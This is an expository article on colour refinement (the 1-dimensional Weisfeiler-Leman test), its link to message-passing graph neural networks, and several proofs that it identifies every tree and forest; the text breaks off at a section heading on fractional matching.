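# Colour refinement on trees and forests, and what message-passing networks can distinguish

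## What are colour refinement and message-passing networks?

Colour refinement is a procedure for telling graphs apart. It gives every vertex a colour, then in each round replaces that colour with a new one that encodes both the old colour and the colours of the vertex's neighbours. It stops when a round no longer separates any vertices that shared a colour. If two graphs end with different collections of colours, they cannot have the same structure. The procedure is also called the 1-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, or 1-WL. A message-passing network is a neural network for graph data, such as molecules or social networks. It works in nearly the same way but uses vectors of numbers instead of colours, so we can use theorems about colour refinement to study what these networks can compute.

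### Graphs and isomorphism

A graph has a finite set of vertices and a set of edges, each joining two different vertices. The neighbours of a vertex $v$ are the vertices that share an edge with it. We write $N(v)$ for the set of neighbours of $v$, and the degree of $v$ is the size of this set. We write $n$ for the number of vertices and $m$ for the number of edges. Vertices may carry labels, such as the chemical element when a vertex represents an atom.

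A path is a sequence of distinct vertices in which each has an edge to the next. A cycle is a path of three or more vertices together with an edge from its last vertex to its first. A graph is connected if there is a path between any two of its vertices, and a graph that is not connected consists of two or more connected components. A forest is a graph without cycles, and a tree is a connected forest, so the components of a forest are trees. A tree with $n$ vertices has $n-1$ edges.

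*Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* (Grohe and Neuen, 2020) defines an isomorphism from a graph $G$ to a graph $H$ as a one-to-one matching of their vertices in which two vertices of $G$ are neighbours exactly when their matches in $H$ are. If the graphs have labels, the matching must preserve them too. Isomorphic graphs are the same graph with its vertices in a different order. A computer has to store the vertices in some order, and trying every matching between two graphs with $n$ vertices takes $n!$ steps, so programs compute quantities that do not depend on the order.

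A graph invariant is a quantity that takes the same value on any two isomorphic graphs, such as the number of edges or the list of degrees. Two graphs with different values cannot be isomorphic, but non-isomorphic graphs can share a value. For example, the path with five vertices and the graph made of a triangle and a separate edge both have five vertices, four edges and the degrees 1, 1, 2, 2, 2. An invariant is complete on a class of graphs if any two graphs in the class with the same value are isomorphic. The number of vertices is complete on the class of all paths, but far from complete on the class of all graphs.

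### The recolouring rule

Colour refinement produces an invariant much finer than the list of degrees. In round 0 each vertex has its label as its colour, or all vertices have one common colour if the graph has no labels. From then on every vertex $v$ gets the colour

$$C^{(i+1)}(v) = \big(C^{(i)}(v),\ \{\!\{\,C^{(i)}(w) : w \in N(v)\,\}\!\}\big).$$

The double braces denote a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repetitions count. A vertex with two red neighbours and one blue one therefore gets a different new colour from a vertex with one red and two blue. Arvind, Köbler and colleagues (2015) give the rule in this form in *Graph Isomorphism, Color Refinement, and Compactness*. Because each new colour contains the old one, vertices with different colours never share a colour in later rounds. Each round either splits some group of equally coloured vertices or leaves the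 grouping unchanged. Once a round leaves it unchanged, no later round can change it, so the procedure stops. The final grouping is called the stable partition, and its groups are called cells. Since $n$ vertices can form at most $n$ groups, at most $n-1$ rounds split a group.

Taken literally, the rule nests colours inside colours, so their names grow exponentially long, as Arvind and colleagues point out. Only equality between colours matters, so an implementation gives each distinct pair a short new name after every round.

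The path with five vertices $a, b, c, d, e$, in that order, illustrates the process. In round 0 all five have colour 0. The two ends have one neighbour each and the inner vertices have two, so round 1 produces the pairs $(0, \{\!\{0\}\!\})$ and $(0, \{\!\{0,0\}\!\})$, which we can call 1 and 2. On any unlabelled graph, round 1 sorts the vertices by degree. Round 2 produces three different colours on this path. The ends have the pair $(1, \{\!\{2\}\!\})$, $b$ and $d$ have $(2, \{\!\{1,2\}\!\})$ because each is next to one end, and the middle vertex $c$ has $(2, \{\!\{2,2\}\!\})$.

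| Round | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Round 3 yields $(3, \{\!\{4\}\!\})$, $(4, \{\!\{3,5\}\!\})$ and $(5, \{\!\{4,4\}\!\})$. These three colours group the vertices as before, so the procedure stops. The cells are $\{a,e\}$, $\{b,d\}$ and $\{c\}$. They cannot split further, because reversing the path is an isomorphism of the path with itself that swaps $a$ with $e$ and $b$ with $d$.

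To compare two graphs, one runs the procedure on both at once with a common list of colour names and checks after each round whether the two multisets of colours agree. Without the common list, the procedure could not distinguish a cycle of four vertices from a pair of separate edges. Each graph has a single cell of four vertices, but these vertices have two neighbours in the cycle and only one in the pair of edges, so a common list gives them different colours. Arvind and colleagues note that if two graphs with $n$ vertices each have the same multiset of colours after $n$ rounds, they will agree in every later round.

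The triangle with a separate edge matches the five-vertex path through round 1, with two vertices of colour 1 and three of colour 2. In round 2, all three triangle vertices have the pair $(2, \{\!\{2,2\}\!\})$, which is colour 5, and the two ends of the edge have the new pair $(1, \{\!\{1\}\!\})$. The path has only one vertex of colour 5, so the graphs are not isomorphic. Different colour counts always rule out an isomorphism, because an isomorphism matches vertices of equal colour in every round. It does so in round 0, and if it does so in one round, it does so in the next, because it maps neighbours to neighbours.

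### Distinguishing and identifying

Two graphs that the test cannot separate may still be non-isomorphic. Grohe and Neuen give the standard example of a six-vertex cycle and a graph made of two separate triangles. Every vertex in both graphs has two neighbours, so all twelve vertices have the same colour in every round. The test therefore cannot separate the graphs, even though one is connected and the other is not.

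Colour refinement *distinguishes* two graphs if it gives them different multisets of colours. It *identifies* a graph if it distinguishes that graph from every graph not isomorphic to it, and Arvind and colleagues call such a graph amenable. A single run of the procedure can settle whether it distinguishes two graphs, but the claim that it identifies a graph covers infinitely many pairs, and one counterexample refutes it. For example, colour refinement distinguishes the six-vertex cycle from the six-vertex path in the first round, but it does not identify the cycle, because it gives two disjoint triangles the same multiset of colours.

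Identifying every graph in a class is stronger than being complete on the class. A test that separates all trees from one another is complete on trees, but it might still fail to distinguish some tree from a graph that contains a cycle. For example, degrees alone do not distinguish the five-vertex path from the triangle and edge. Colour refinement identifies every tree and forest, so it also distinguishes them from all graphs that contain cycles.

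The test is also fast. A direct implementation may need close to $n$ rounds and goes through every edge in each, so it can take time of the order of $nm$. In 1982 Cardon and Crochemore found a faster method, and Grohe and Neuen state its running time as $O((n+m)\log n)$, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a constant times that expression. The method saves time because when a cell splits, the program can leave the largest piece aside and recount neighbours only for the others. Each of those has at most half the vertices of the old cell, so any one vertex takes part in only about $\log_2 n$ recounts. Grohe and Neuen add that the method computes the stable partition, not the nested colours. On a tree, where $m = n-1$, the bound is $O(n \log n)$.

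### Where the test came from

Several people arrived at the idea in the 1960s. Weisfeiler (1976), in *On Construction and Identification of Graphs*, names Unger, Morgan and Nagle as the oldest sources for describing each vertex by its surroundings. Unger's 1964 paper presented a program for testing whether two directed graphs are isomorphic. Morgan's 1965 paper described how the Chemical Abstracts Service, which indexes chemical compounds, could generate a unique description of each molecule.

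Morgan's method is similar to colour refinement but keeps less information. *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (Morris, Lipman and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula. Each atom starts with its degree, and in every later round its value becomes the sum of its neighbours' values, until the number of different values stops growing. A sum loses information, since neighbours with values 1 and 3 give the same total as neighbours with 2 and 2. The method also discards the atom's own previous value. On the five-vertex path, the values are 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 at first, then 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, and then 3, 6, 6, 6, 3, so the middle vertex again has the same value as its neighbours. Morgan's method then stops and returns to the values from the previous round. Colour refinement avoids this problem because it keeps each vertex's old colour and the full multiset of its neighbours' colours.

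The test takes its present name from a 1968 paper by Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman. According to Marciuš (2024), in *Weisfeiler-Lemanov algoritam*, the paper opens with the vertex procedure, but the rest is about a stronger procedure that colours ordered pairs of vertices. The stronger procedure refines a pair's colour by counting the two-step walks between its members that have a given sequence of colours (Weisstein, *Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm*). It is now called the 2-dimensional test and belongs to a family, k-WL, that colours $k$ vertices at a time. The vertex procedure had become familiar as "naive vertex classification" by the time Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992), in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification*, proposed calling it the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Lehman method. (The spelling varies; Leman himself preferred it without the "h".) Strictly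 speaking, 1-WL also counts the colours of non-neighbours, but Morris and colleagues note that this makes no difference when comparing whole graphs, and most authors treat "1-WL" and "colour refinement" as synonyms.

Sources differ on whom to credit for colour refinement. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites Morgan, while Morris and colleagues cite the 1968 paper. Unger's program is older than both Morgan's work and the 1968 paper. Arvind and colleagues credit Jack Edmonds with the result on trees.

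### Message-passing networks

The test entered machine learning as a way to measure how similar two graphs are. In 2009 Shervashidze and Borgwardt ran it for a fixed number of rounds, counted how often each colour occurred in each round, and compared two graphs by the inner product of their lists of counts. This works well, but colours have no degrees of similarity, so two vertices whose surroundings differ in one distant atom just have different colours. Message-passing networks replace the colours with vectors, which can be nearly equal, and learn from examples how to compute them.

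Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, describes the general form. Each vertex $v$ starts with a vector $h_v^{(0)}$ that encodes its label. Layer $t$ of the network first aggregates the vectors of the neighbours and then updates the vertex's own:

$$m_v^{(t)} = f_{\text{agg}}\big(\{\!\{\,h_w^{(t-1)} : w \in N(v)\,\}\!\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(t)} = f_{\text{up}}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\, m_v^{(t)}\big).$$

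The aggregation is typically a sum, mean or maximum, often with a small neural network applied to each vector first. A common update is $\sigma(W_1 h_v^{(t-1)} + W_2 m_v^{(t)})$, where the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned in training and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. All vertices use the same functions. If the task concerns the whole graph, for example whether a molecule is toxic, a readout combines the vertex vectors from the last layer, $T$, into one vector. Message passing compares with colour refinement as follows.

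| | Colour refinement | Message-passing network |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $C^{(0)}(v)$ = label of $v$ | $h_v^{(0)}$ = vector for the label of $v$ |
| One round or layer | $C^{(t)}(v) = \big(C^{(t-1)}(v),\ \{\!\{C^{(t-1)}(w)\}\!\}\big)$ | $h_v^{(t)} = f_{\text{up}}\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ f_{\text{agg}}(\{\!\{h_w^{(t-1)}\}\!\})\big)$ |
| Whole graph | $\{\!\{C^{(t)}(v)\}\!\}$ over all $v$ | $f_{\text{read}}\big(\{\!\{h_v^{(T)}\}\!\}\big)$ over all $v$ |

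In the middle row, $w$ runs over the neighbours of $v$. Both columns update a vertex using its previous state and the multiset of its neighbours' states, neither of which depends on the order in which a computer stores the vertices. The network's output is therefore also an invariant. The test runs until the colouring is stable, whereas a network has a fixed number of layers. After $t$ layers, a vertex's vector can depend only on what lies within $t$ steps of it.

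The other difference is that the test keeps every distinction by definition, while $f_{\text{agg}}$, $f_{\text{up}}$ and $f_{\text{read}}$ may give the same result for different inputs. For example, a network might store one number per vertex, initially 1, and in each layer triple that number and add the sum of the neighbours' numbers. On the five-vertex path, two layers give 17, 24, 25, 24, 17, which groups the vertices as colour refinement did. On the triangle and separate edge, they give 25 for each vertex of the triangle and 16 for each end of the edge. The vertex values differ between the graphs, but a readout that adds them up returns 107 for both. Adding the squares instead distinguishes the graphs (2355 against 2387), as does using a third layer before the plain sum (501 against 503).

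In October 2018, two groups, with Christopher Morris and Keyulu Xu as first authors, posted papers that both appeared at conferences in 2019. They proved that no message-passing network can distinguish two graphs that colour refinement does not, and that networks with suitable functions and enough layers distinguish every pair that it does.

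## Why do the colours determine every tree and forest?

If a forest $F$ and a graph $H$ have the same multiset of colours in every round of colour refinement, then $H$ is isomorphic to $F$. We do not need to assume that $H$ is a forest or that it has the same number of components as $F$. The proof uses the fact that a vertex's colour describes the tree we get by walking outwards from that vertex. In a forest, this tree is the vertex's component, so one colour determines a whole component, and counting colours gives the number of components of each shape.

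### Unrolling a graph along its walks

A walk is a sequence of vertices in which each vertex is a neighbour of the next. Unlike a path, it may visit a vertex twice. The walks that start at a vertex $v$ form a rooted tree. The root is the walk that consists of $v$ alone, and the children of a walk are the walks that extend it by one step. Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018), in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman*, call this tree the unfolding of the graph at $v$, and *Smoothed analysis for graph isomorphism* (2024) uses a closely related tree called a "view".

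The unfolding at $v$ down to depth $t+1$ consists of a root and, for each neighbour $w$, a copy of the unfolding at $w$ down to depth $t$. The new colour of $v$ likewise contains one colour for each neighbour. By induction, two vertices have the same colour after $t$ rounds exactly when their unfoldings agree down to depth $t$. Dell and colleagues credit this observation to Dana Angluin's 1980 paper on networks of processors.

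A drawback of the unfolding for our purpose is that a walk may turn straight back. On a single edge with ends $a$ and $b$, the walks from $a$ are $a$, $ab$, $aba$, $abab$ and so on, so this two-vertex graph unfolds into an infinite path. Krebs and Verbitsky (2014), in *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic*, therefore keep only the walks $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_k$ that never turn straight back, meaning that $x_{i+1} \neq x_{i-1}$ at every step. These walks form a smaller tree called the universal cover. We write $U_v$ for the universal cover rooted at $v$, and $U_v^t$ for the part within $t$ steps of the root. If the graph is disconnected, $U_v$ covers only the component of $v$.

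A single edge is its own universal cover. We can walk around a triangle forever in either direction, so its universal cover is a path that is infinite in both directions. The universal cover of a six-vertex cycle is the same infinite path, which is why colour refinement cannot distinguish the cycle from two triangles.

Each vertex of the cover stands for the last vertex of its walk. Its neighbours in the cover correspond one-to-one to the neighbours of that last vertex in the graph. Moving the root of $U_v$ to a child that stands for $w$ therefore gives $U_w$.

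### Why the step back does no harm

Krebs and Verbitsky prove that two vertices $u$ and $v$ have the same colour after $t$ rounds exactly when $U_u^t$ and $U_v^t$ are isomorphic as rooted trees. For unlabelled graphs, both conditions hold trivially in round 0, and the later rounds follow by induction.

It is easy to show that the cover determines the colour. The tree $U_v^{t+1}$ contains everything within $t$ steps of each child of its root, so it determines $U_w^t$ for every neighbour $w$ of $v$, and it also determines $U_v^t$. By the induction hypothesis, these trees determine the colours of $v$ and its neighbours after $t$ rounds, and those colours make up the new colour of $v$.

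Recovering the cover from the colour is harder. The new colour of $v$ determines $U_w^t$ for each neighbour $w$, but $U_w^t$ includes the walks that begin by stepping from $w$ to $v$. In $U_v$ those walks would go from $v$ to $w$ and straight back, so we have to remove them. However, the colour does not mark which branch of $U_w^t$ leads to $v$.

We can find the shape of that branch by going back and forth between $v$ and $w$. Let $B_t(v \to w)$ be the branch of $U_v$ that begins with the step to $w$, down to $t$ steps below $w$. It is $U_w^t$ without the branch that leads back to $v$:

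$$B_t(v \to w) = U_w^t \ominus B_{t-1}(w \to v).$$

Here $\ominus$ means that we delete one branch of the given shape from the root. If several branches have that shape, it makes no difference which one we delete. The same formula, with $v$ and $w$ exchanged and one level less, gives the branch to be deleted:

$$B_{t-1}(w \to v) = U_v^{t-1} \ominus B_{t-2}(v \to w).$$

We continue until we reach $B_0$, which is a single vertex. The only trees we need are shallower parts of $U_v^t$ and $U_w^t$. The new colour of $v$ determines both of these, so it also determines every branch $B_t(v \to w)$. The root and these branches form $U_v^{t+1}$, which completes the induction. Krebs and Verbitsky do the same cancellation in the opposite direction, working from depth 0 downwards two levels at a time.

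The five-vertex path $a, b, c, d, e$ illustrates the subtraction. After one round, the colours of $b$'s neighbours give $U_a^1$, a root with one child, and $U_c^1$, a root with two children. In each, one child stands for $b$. Deleting that child leaves $a$ on its own and $c$ with one child, so $U_b^2$ is a root with two children, one of which has a child. This matches the part of the path within two steps of $b$, which has $a$ on one side and $c$ followed by $d$ on the other.

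### From covers to components

In a tree, every walk that never turns straight back is a path, because the stretch between two visits to the same vertex would contain a cycle. A tree has exactly one path from $v$ to each of its vertices, so $U_v$ is the tree itself with $v$ as its root. Arvind, Köbler and Verbitsky (2024) point out in *On the Expressibility of the Reconstructional Color Refinement* that the cover of a connected graph with a cycle is infinite. From any vertex we can walk to the cycle and then go round it as long as we like.

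Let $F$ be a forest with $n$ vertices, and let $H$ be any graph with the same multiset of colours as $F$ in every round. Then $H$ also has $n$ vertices. A path in $F$ has at most $n-1$ edges, so no cover in $F$ reaches depth $n$. The colours of round $n$ determine the covers down to depth $n$, so no cover in $H$ reaches that depth either. The covers of a component with a cycle are infinite, so $H$ is a forest.

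Counting edges could not replace this argument. A connected graph with $n$ vertices is a tree exactly when it has $n-1$ edges, but a disconnected graph with $n-1$ edges can contain a cycle. For example, a triangle and a separate edge together have five vertices and four edges.

We need this step because the theorem compares a forest with all graphs, not only with other forests. *Color Refinement Distinguishes Connected Rooted Outerplanar Graphs* (Coste, Csikós and Viennot, 2026) points out that colour refinement distinguishes cycles from one another, but not always from other graphs. Cycles of different lengths have different numbers of vertices, but colour refinement cannot tell the six-vertex cycle from two disjoint triangles.

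It remains to count the components. In round $n$, the colour of a vertex in $F$ or $H$ determines its entire component, with that vertex marked as the root. If we ignore the mark, we have the component up to isomorphism. Let $T$ be a tree with $|T|$ vertices. Each copy of $T$ in the forest contributes exactly $|T|$ vertices whose colours encode $T$ with some choice of root, and no other vertex has such a colour. Therefore

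$$\text{number of copies of } T = \frac{\text{number of vertices whose colours encode } T}{|T|}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for $F$ and $H$, so the two forests contain the same number of copies of every tree and are therefore isomorphic, which proves the theorem. The proof uses round $n$ for convenience, but most forests need far fewer rounds.

### Why the theorem for trees is not enough

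Colour refinement can identify every component of a graph without identifying the whole graph, so proving the theorem for trees does not by itself prove it for forests. Write $C_k$ for the cycle with $k$ vertices and $G+H$ for the disjoint union of $G$ and $H$. Colour refinement identifies $C_3$, because no other graph has exactly three vertices, all of degree 2. It identifies $C_4$ for the same reason. But it does not identify $C_3 + C_4$, as Arvind and colleagues note in their 2015 paper, because $C_7$ also has seven vertices, all of degree 2.

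An infinite universal cover does not determine the size of the component. Every vertex of $C_3$, $C_4$ and $C_7$ has the same infinite path as its cover, so we do not know which component size to divide the number of vertices by to count the components. A finite cover does determine the size, because a connected graph whose universal cover is a finite tree is that tree. Even a single final colour is enough to identify a tree among connected graphs, since two connected graphs that share a final colour have isomorphic universal covers.

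A graph with an unidentified component is itself unidentified. Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues note in *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* (2018) that if colour refinement can distinguish neither $A$ from $B$ nor $A'$ from $B'$, then it cannot distinguish $A+A'$ from $B+B'$. The result follows when $A'$ and $B'$ are the same graph. The converse is false, since $C_3$ and $C_4$ are both identified but $C_3+C_4$ is not.

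### Three pairs with equal degrees

The two graphs in each pair below have the same list of degrees, so round 1 cannot separate them, but round 2 does. The first pair is two spiders. A spider is a tree made of a central vertex with several paths, called legs, attached to it. One spider has legs with 1, 2 and 2 vertices, and the other has legs with 1, 1 and 3. In the table, 3:{1,2,2} stands for a vertex of degree 3 whose neighbours have degrees 1, 2 and 2.

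| Pair | Degrees in both graphs | Round 2 in the first graph | Round 2 in the second graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider 1,2,2 and spider 1,1,3 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3:{1,2,2} once, 2:{1,3} twice, 1:{3} once, 1:{2} twice | 3:{1,1,2} once, 2:{2,3} once, 2:{1,2} once, 1:{3} twice, 1:{2} once |
| $P_3+P_3$ and $P_2+P_4$ | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2:{1,1} twice, 1:{2} four times | 2:{1,2} twice, 1:{2} twice, 1:{1} twice |
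| $P_5$ and $C_3+P_2$ | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 2:{2,2} once, 2:{1,2} twice, 1:{2} twice | 2:{2,2} three times, 1:{1} twice |

The central vertex would be enough to distinguish the two spiders, because it has two neighbours of degree 2 in the first and only one in the second.

The second pair, $P_3+P_3$ and $P_2+P_4$, has equally many vertices, edges and components. Round 2 separates the two forests, before the colours encode whole components. The ends of $P_3$ and $P_4$ still share the colour 1:{2}, because the cover from either kind of end, down to depth 2, is a path with three vertices. In round 3 the cover from an end of $P_4$ grows by one vertex, while the cover from an end of $P_3$ stays the same. From then on the counting formula applies. In $P_3+P_3$, six vertices have colours that encode $P_3$, which gives $6/3 = 2$ copies. In $P_2+P_4$, the formula gives $2/2 = 1$ copy of $P_2$ and $4/4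 = 1$ copy of $P_4$.

The third pair is the earlier example of a forest and a graph with a cycle. The middle vertex of $P_5$ still shares its colour with the triangle's vertices in round 2 because each has a five-vertex path as its universal cover down to depth 2. In round 3 these colours differ too, because the triangle's covers down to depth 3 have seven vertices, while the cover of the middle vertex already includes both ends of $P_5$ and stays at five.

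### Vertex labels

The theorem also holds for forests with labelled vertices, provided that isomorphisms must preserve the labels. Each vertex of the universal cover then has the label of the vertex it stands for, so $U_v^0$ is a single labelled vertex. The rest of the proof is the same, except that the components being counted are labelled trees.

Colour refinement distinguishes ethanol from dimethyl ether in one round. Both have the formula C₂H₆O, and without the hydrogen atoms both molecules are three-vertex paths, C–C–O for ethanol and C–O–C for the ether. Round 0 gives two carbons and one oxygen in each case. Round 1 gives different colours because the middle vertex is a carbon next to a carbon and an oxygen in ethanol, but an oxygen next to two carbons in the ether.

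Kiefer, Schweitzer and Selman (2018) prove a more general rule in *Graphs Identified by Logics with Counting*. If colour refinement identifies a graph, it still identifies the graph after we add labels or make existing labels finer. This rule fails for the stronger tests that colour pairs or longer tuples of vertices. Such a test can identify a graph but not one of its labelled versions, even though the labels give it more information.

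### A second proof, from the stable partition

Arvind and colleagues prove the theorem for forests without using universal covers. They start from the stable partition, in which all vertices of a cell have the same number of neighbours in any given cell, since otherwise another round would split the cell. In a forest this leaves very few ways to arrange the edges, because every forest with at least one edge has a leaf (a vertex of degree 1).

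All vertices in a cell have the same number of neighbours inside that cell. A forest with at least one edge has a leaf, so that number is 0 or 1. The cell therefore either has no edges inside it, or its edges join its vertices in separate pairs. If there are edges between two cells $X$ and $Y$, those edges also form a forest with a leaf, so the vertices of one cell, say $Y$, have exactly one neighbour each in the other. The edges then form stars of equal size with their centres in $X$, and $X$ has at most as many vertices as $Y$.

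Next, we draw a map with one node for each cell and a line between two cells whenever edges run between them. The map has no cycles. If it had one, we could walk through the forest forever, following that cycle from cell to cell without ever turning straight back. In a finite graph, such a walk is possible only if the graph has a cycle, and a forest has none.

Each connected piece of the map also has at most one cell whose vertices are joined in pairs. The cells never become smaller as we move outwards from that cell, or from a smallest cell if there are no pairs. To see why, consider a path of cells in the map. Each vertex of an inner cell has a neighbour in the cell before and in the cell after. Each vertex of an end cell also has at least two neighbours if that cell has fewer vertices than the cell next to it, or if its vertices are joined in pairs. If this happened at both ends, every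 vertex in these cells would have at least two neighbours among them. A finite graph with this property must contain a cycle, so this cannot happen in a forest.

Let $H$ be a graph with the same colours as the forest. Every cell of the forest has a counterpart in $H$ with the same colour, the same number of vertices and the same numbers of neighbours in each cell. We can now build an isomorphism piece by piece:

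1. In each piece of the map, match the starting cell with its counterpart in any way that sends pairs to pairs.
2. Move outwards to a neighbouring cell $Y$ from a cell $X$ that already has its matches. Each vertex of $Y$ hangs from exactly one vertex of $X$, and all vertices of $X$ carry equally many. Match the vertices that hang from $x$ with those that hang from the match of $x$, in any order.
3. Repeat until every cell has its matches.

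Since the map has no cycles, we reach each cell by only one route, so no edge can conflict with an earlier choice. The resulting matching is an isomorphism, so this argument also rules out every graph $H$ with cycles. For $P_3+P_3$, the starting cell contains the two middle vertices and the other cell contains the four ends, two adjacent to each middle vertex. The proof fails for $C_3+C_4$ because its only cell has seven vertices with two neighbours each, and these can also be arranged as $C_7$.

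In a forest, the cells also show which vertices are interchangeable. If two vertices have the same final colour, some isomorphism between their components takes one vertex to the other. Applying it within one component, or using it to swap two components, while fixing all other vertices gives an isomorphism of the forest with itself. Kiefer and colleagues prove that the cells have this property in every identified graph. The property fails in $C_3+C_4$, where all seven vertices share a cell but no isomorphism of the graph with itself takes a vertex of the triangle to a vertex of the square.

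### Removing the leaves

Kiefer and colleagues give a shorter argument by induction. They observe that colour refinement identifies a graph if it identifies every labelled version of the graph that remains after we remove all leaves. We label each remaining vertex with how many leaves it lost and which labels they had. The colours of the original graph determine this information, and we can use it to put the leaves back.

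The first removal takes three leaves from each of the two spiders, and a three-vertex path remains. In the spider with legs 1, 2 and 2, each vertex of this path has lost one leaf, so the labels are 1, 1, 1. In the other spider they are 2, 0, 1. To decide whether the two six-vertex trees are isomorphic, it is now enough to compare the two labelled paths.

Each removal of leaves makes the forest smaller, until only isolated vertices and single edges remain. Colour refinement identifies these by counting labels. In a single-edge component, both vertices are leaves, so removing them would leave no vertex to carry the record. We can instead count these components directly from their colours.

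The induction requires the removal to proceed the same way in any two graphs with the same colours. *Sharp Bounds for Common Spanning Forests under Color Refinement* (Zhu, 2026) explains why it does. Suppose we repeatedly delete all vertices that have at most one neighbour left. Vertices of the same final colour have equally many neighbours of each colour. If every earlier step deleted all vertices of each colour it touched, they also have equally many neighbours left, so they are deleted in the same step, whichever graph they belong to. The deletion removes every vertex of a forest but never removes a vertex on a cycle, which is another reason why a graph with a cycle cannot have the same colours as a forest.

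### The classical algorithm for trees

*The Design and Analysis of Computer Algorithms* (Aho, Hopcroft and Ullman, 1974) describes a faster way to compare rooted trees. The method works from the leaves up to the root, giving each vertex a code. Every leaf gets the same code, and any other vertex gets the codes of its children, sorted and enclosed in brackets. Two rooted trees are isomorphic exactly when their roots have the same code. If the program replaces the codes on each level with small numbers, it takes time proportional to the number of vertices.

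If a tree has no root, we must choose one in a way that does not depend on how the computer stores the tree. The usual choice is the centre, which we find by repeatedly removing all the leaves until one or two vertices remain. The centre of the spider with legs of length 1, 2 and 2 is the vertex of degree 3, and the tree's code is (()(())(())). The centre of the spider with legs of length 1, 1 and 3 is the first vertex of the long leg, and the code is ((()())(())). If two vertices remain, we can compute the code from each and keep the one that comes first alphabetically.

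The classical algorithm and colour refinement both describe a vertex by the multiset of its neighbours' descriptions, and both replace long descriptions with short names. The classical algorithm leaves out the neighbour on the way to the root, so a vertex's code describes only the part of the tree below it, and the algorithm computes each code only once. Colour refinement has no root, so it includes every neighbour. It recolours vertices repeatedly, and each vertex's final colour describes the whole tree as seen from that vertex. The subtraction argument of Krebs and Verbitsky shows that including the extra neighbour loses no information.

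The classical algorithm runs in linear time on trees, slightly better than the $O(n \log n)$ bound for colour refinement, but it needs a tree as input. Vertices on a cycle never become leaves, so they never receive a code, and the program has to check for cycles first. Colour refinement runs on any graph and needs no such check, because a forest and a graph with a cycle always end with different colours.

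## What does the theorem say in logic, linear programming and pattern counting?

Colour refinement fails to distinguish any two given graphs exactly when the same sentences of a certain small logic are true of both. This is also equivalent to a certain linear program having a solution, and to every tree having the same number of maps into each graph. Since colour refinement identifies every forest, each equivalence also gives a new way to identify a forest.

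### A description with two variables

In first-order logic on graphs, variables stand for vertices. The basic formulas are $x \sim y$, which means that $x$ and $y$ are neighbours, and $x = y$. We combine formulas with "and" ($\wedge$), "or", "not" ($\neg$) and quantifiers such as $\exists x$, "there is a vertex $x$ such that". The counting quantifier $\exists^{\geq k}x$ means "there are at least $k$ vertices $x$ such that", and $\exists^{=k}x$ means "there are exactly $k$". The logic C² consists of the formulas that use only the two variables $x$ and $y$, each as often as needed. A sentence is a formula in which a quantifier governs every variable, so it is either true or false of a given graph.

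Immerman and Lander proved in 1990 that colour refinement distinguishes two graphs exactly when some C² sentence is true of one and false of the other. To get from colours to sentences, we translate each colour into a formula that states the vertex's old colour and its number of neighbours of each colour. If $\varphi_c(y)$ means that $y$ has colour $c$, then

$$\exists^{=k}y\,\big(x\sim y\ \wedge\ \varphi_c(y)\big)$$

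means that $x$ has exactly $k$ neighbours of colour $c$. Inside $\varphi_c(y)$ we no longer need the old value of $x$, so we can use $x$ again for the neighbours of $y$. Two variables are therefore enough for any number of rounds, and each round adds one level of nested quantifiers.

For the other direction, suppose that two graphs have the same final colours. Let $x$ stand for $a$ in one graph and for $b$ in the other, where $a$ and $b$ have the same colour. Then $a$ and $b$ have equally many neighbours of each colour, and equally many non-neighbours of each colour. We can therefore pair up all the vertices of the two graphs so that $a$ goes with $b$, neighbours of $a$ go with neighbours of $b$, and colours agree. Any choice of $y$ in one graph has a partner with the same colour and the same relation to $x$, so every count of possible values of $y$ is the same in both graphs. We can then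 drop $x$ and repeat the argument from $y$. *Pebble Games and Linear Equations* (Grohe and Otto, 2018) presents this pairing as a game, due to Lauri Hella, in which one player proposes the pairing and the other looks for a flaw in it.

It follows that every forest has a C² sentence that is true of that forest and of no other graph, up to isomorphism. For a forest with $n$ vertices, the sentence can state the number of vertices and how many of them have each colour after $n$ rounds. A small tree often has a shorter one. This sentence defines the five-vertex path $P_5$:

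$$\begin{aligned}&\exists^{=5}x\,(x=x)\ \wedge\ \exists^{=2}x\,\exists^{=1}y\,(x\sim y)\ \wedge\ \exists^{=3}x\,\exists^{=2}y\,(x\sim y)\\ &\wedge\ \neg\exists x\,\big(\exists^{=1}y\,(x\sim y)\ \wedge\ \exists y\,(x\sim y\ \wedge\ \exists^{=1}x\,(y\sim x))\big)\end{aligned}$$

The first line requires five vertices, two with exactly one neighbour and three with exactly two. Only $P_5$ and the triangle with a separate edge meet these conditions. The second line forbids two neighbouring vertices of degree 1, which rules out the triangle with a separate edge. The innermost quantifier in the second line reuses $x$.

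In *Logical Complexity of Graphs*, Pikhurko and Verbitsky (2010) define any finite graph with $n$ vertices by a sentence with $n+1$ variables and no counting quantifiers. They assign a variable to each vertex, specify which pairs are neighbours and use the remaining variable to rule out another vertex. The theorem on forests reduces the number of variables to two, but only because C² has counting quantifiers. Without them, $k$ variables cannot distinguish a star with $k$ leaves from a star with $k+1$, since no formula can refer to all $k+1$ leaves at once. No first-order sentence holds for exactly the connected graphs, as Pikhurko and Verbitsky also point out, so we need a separate sentence for each tree.

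### Matching vertices in fractions

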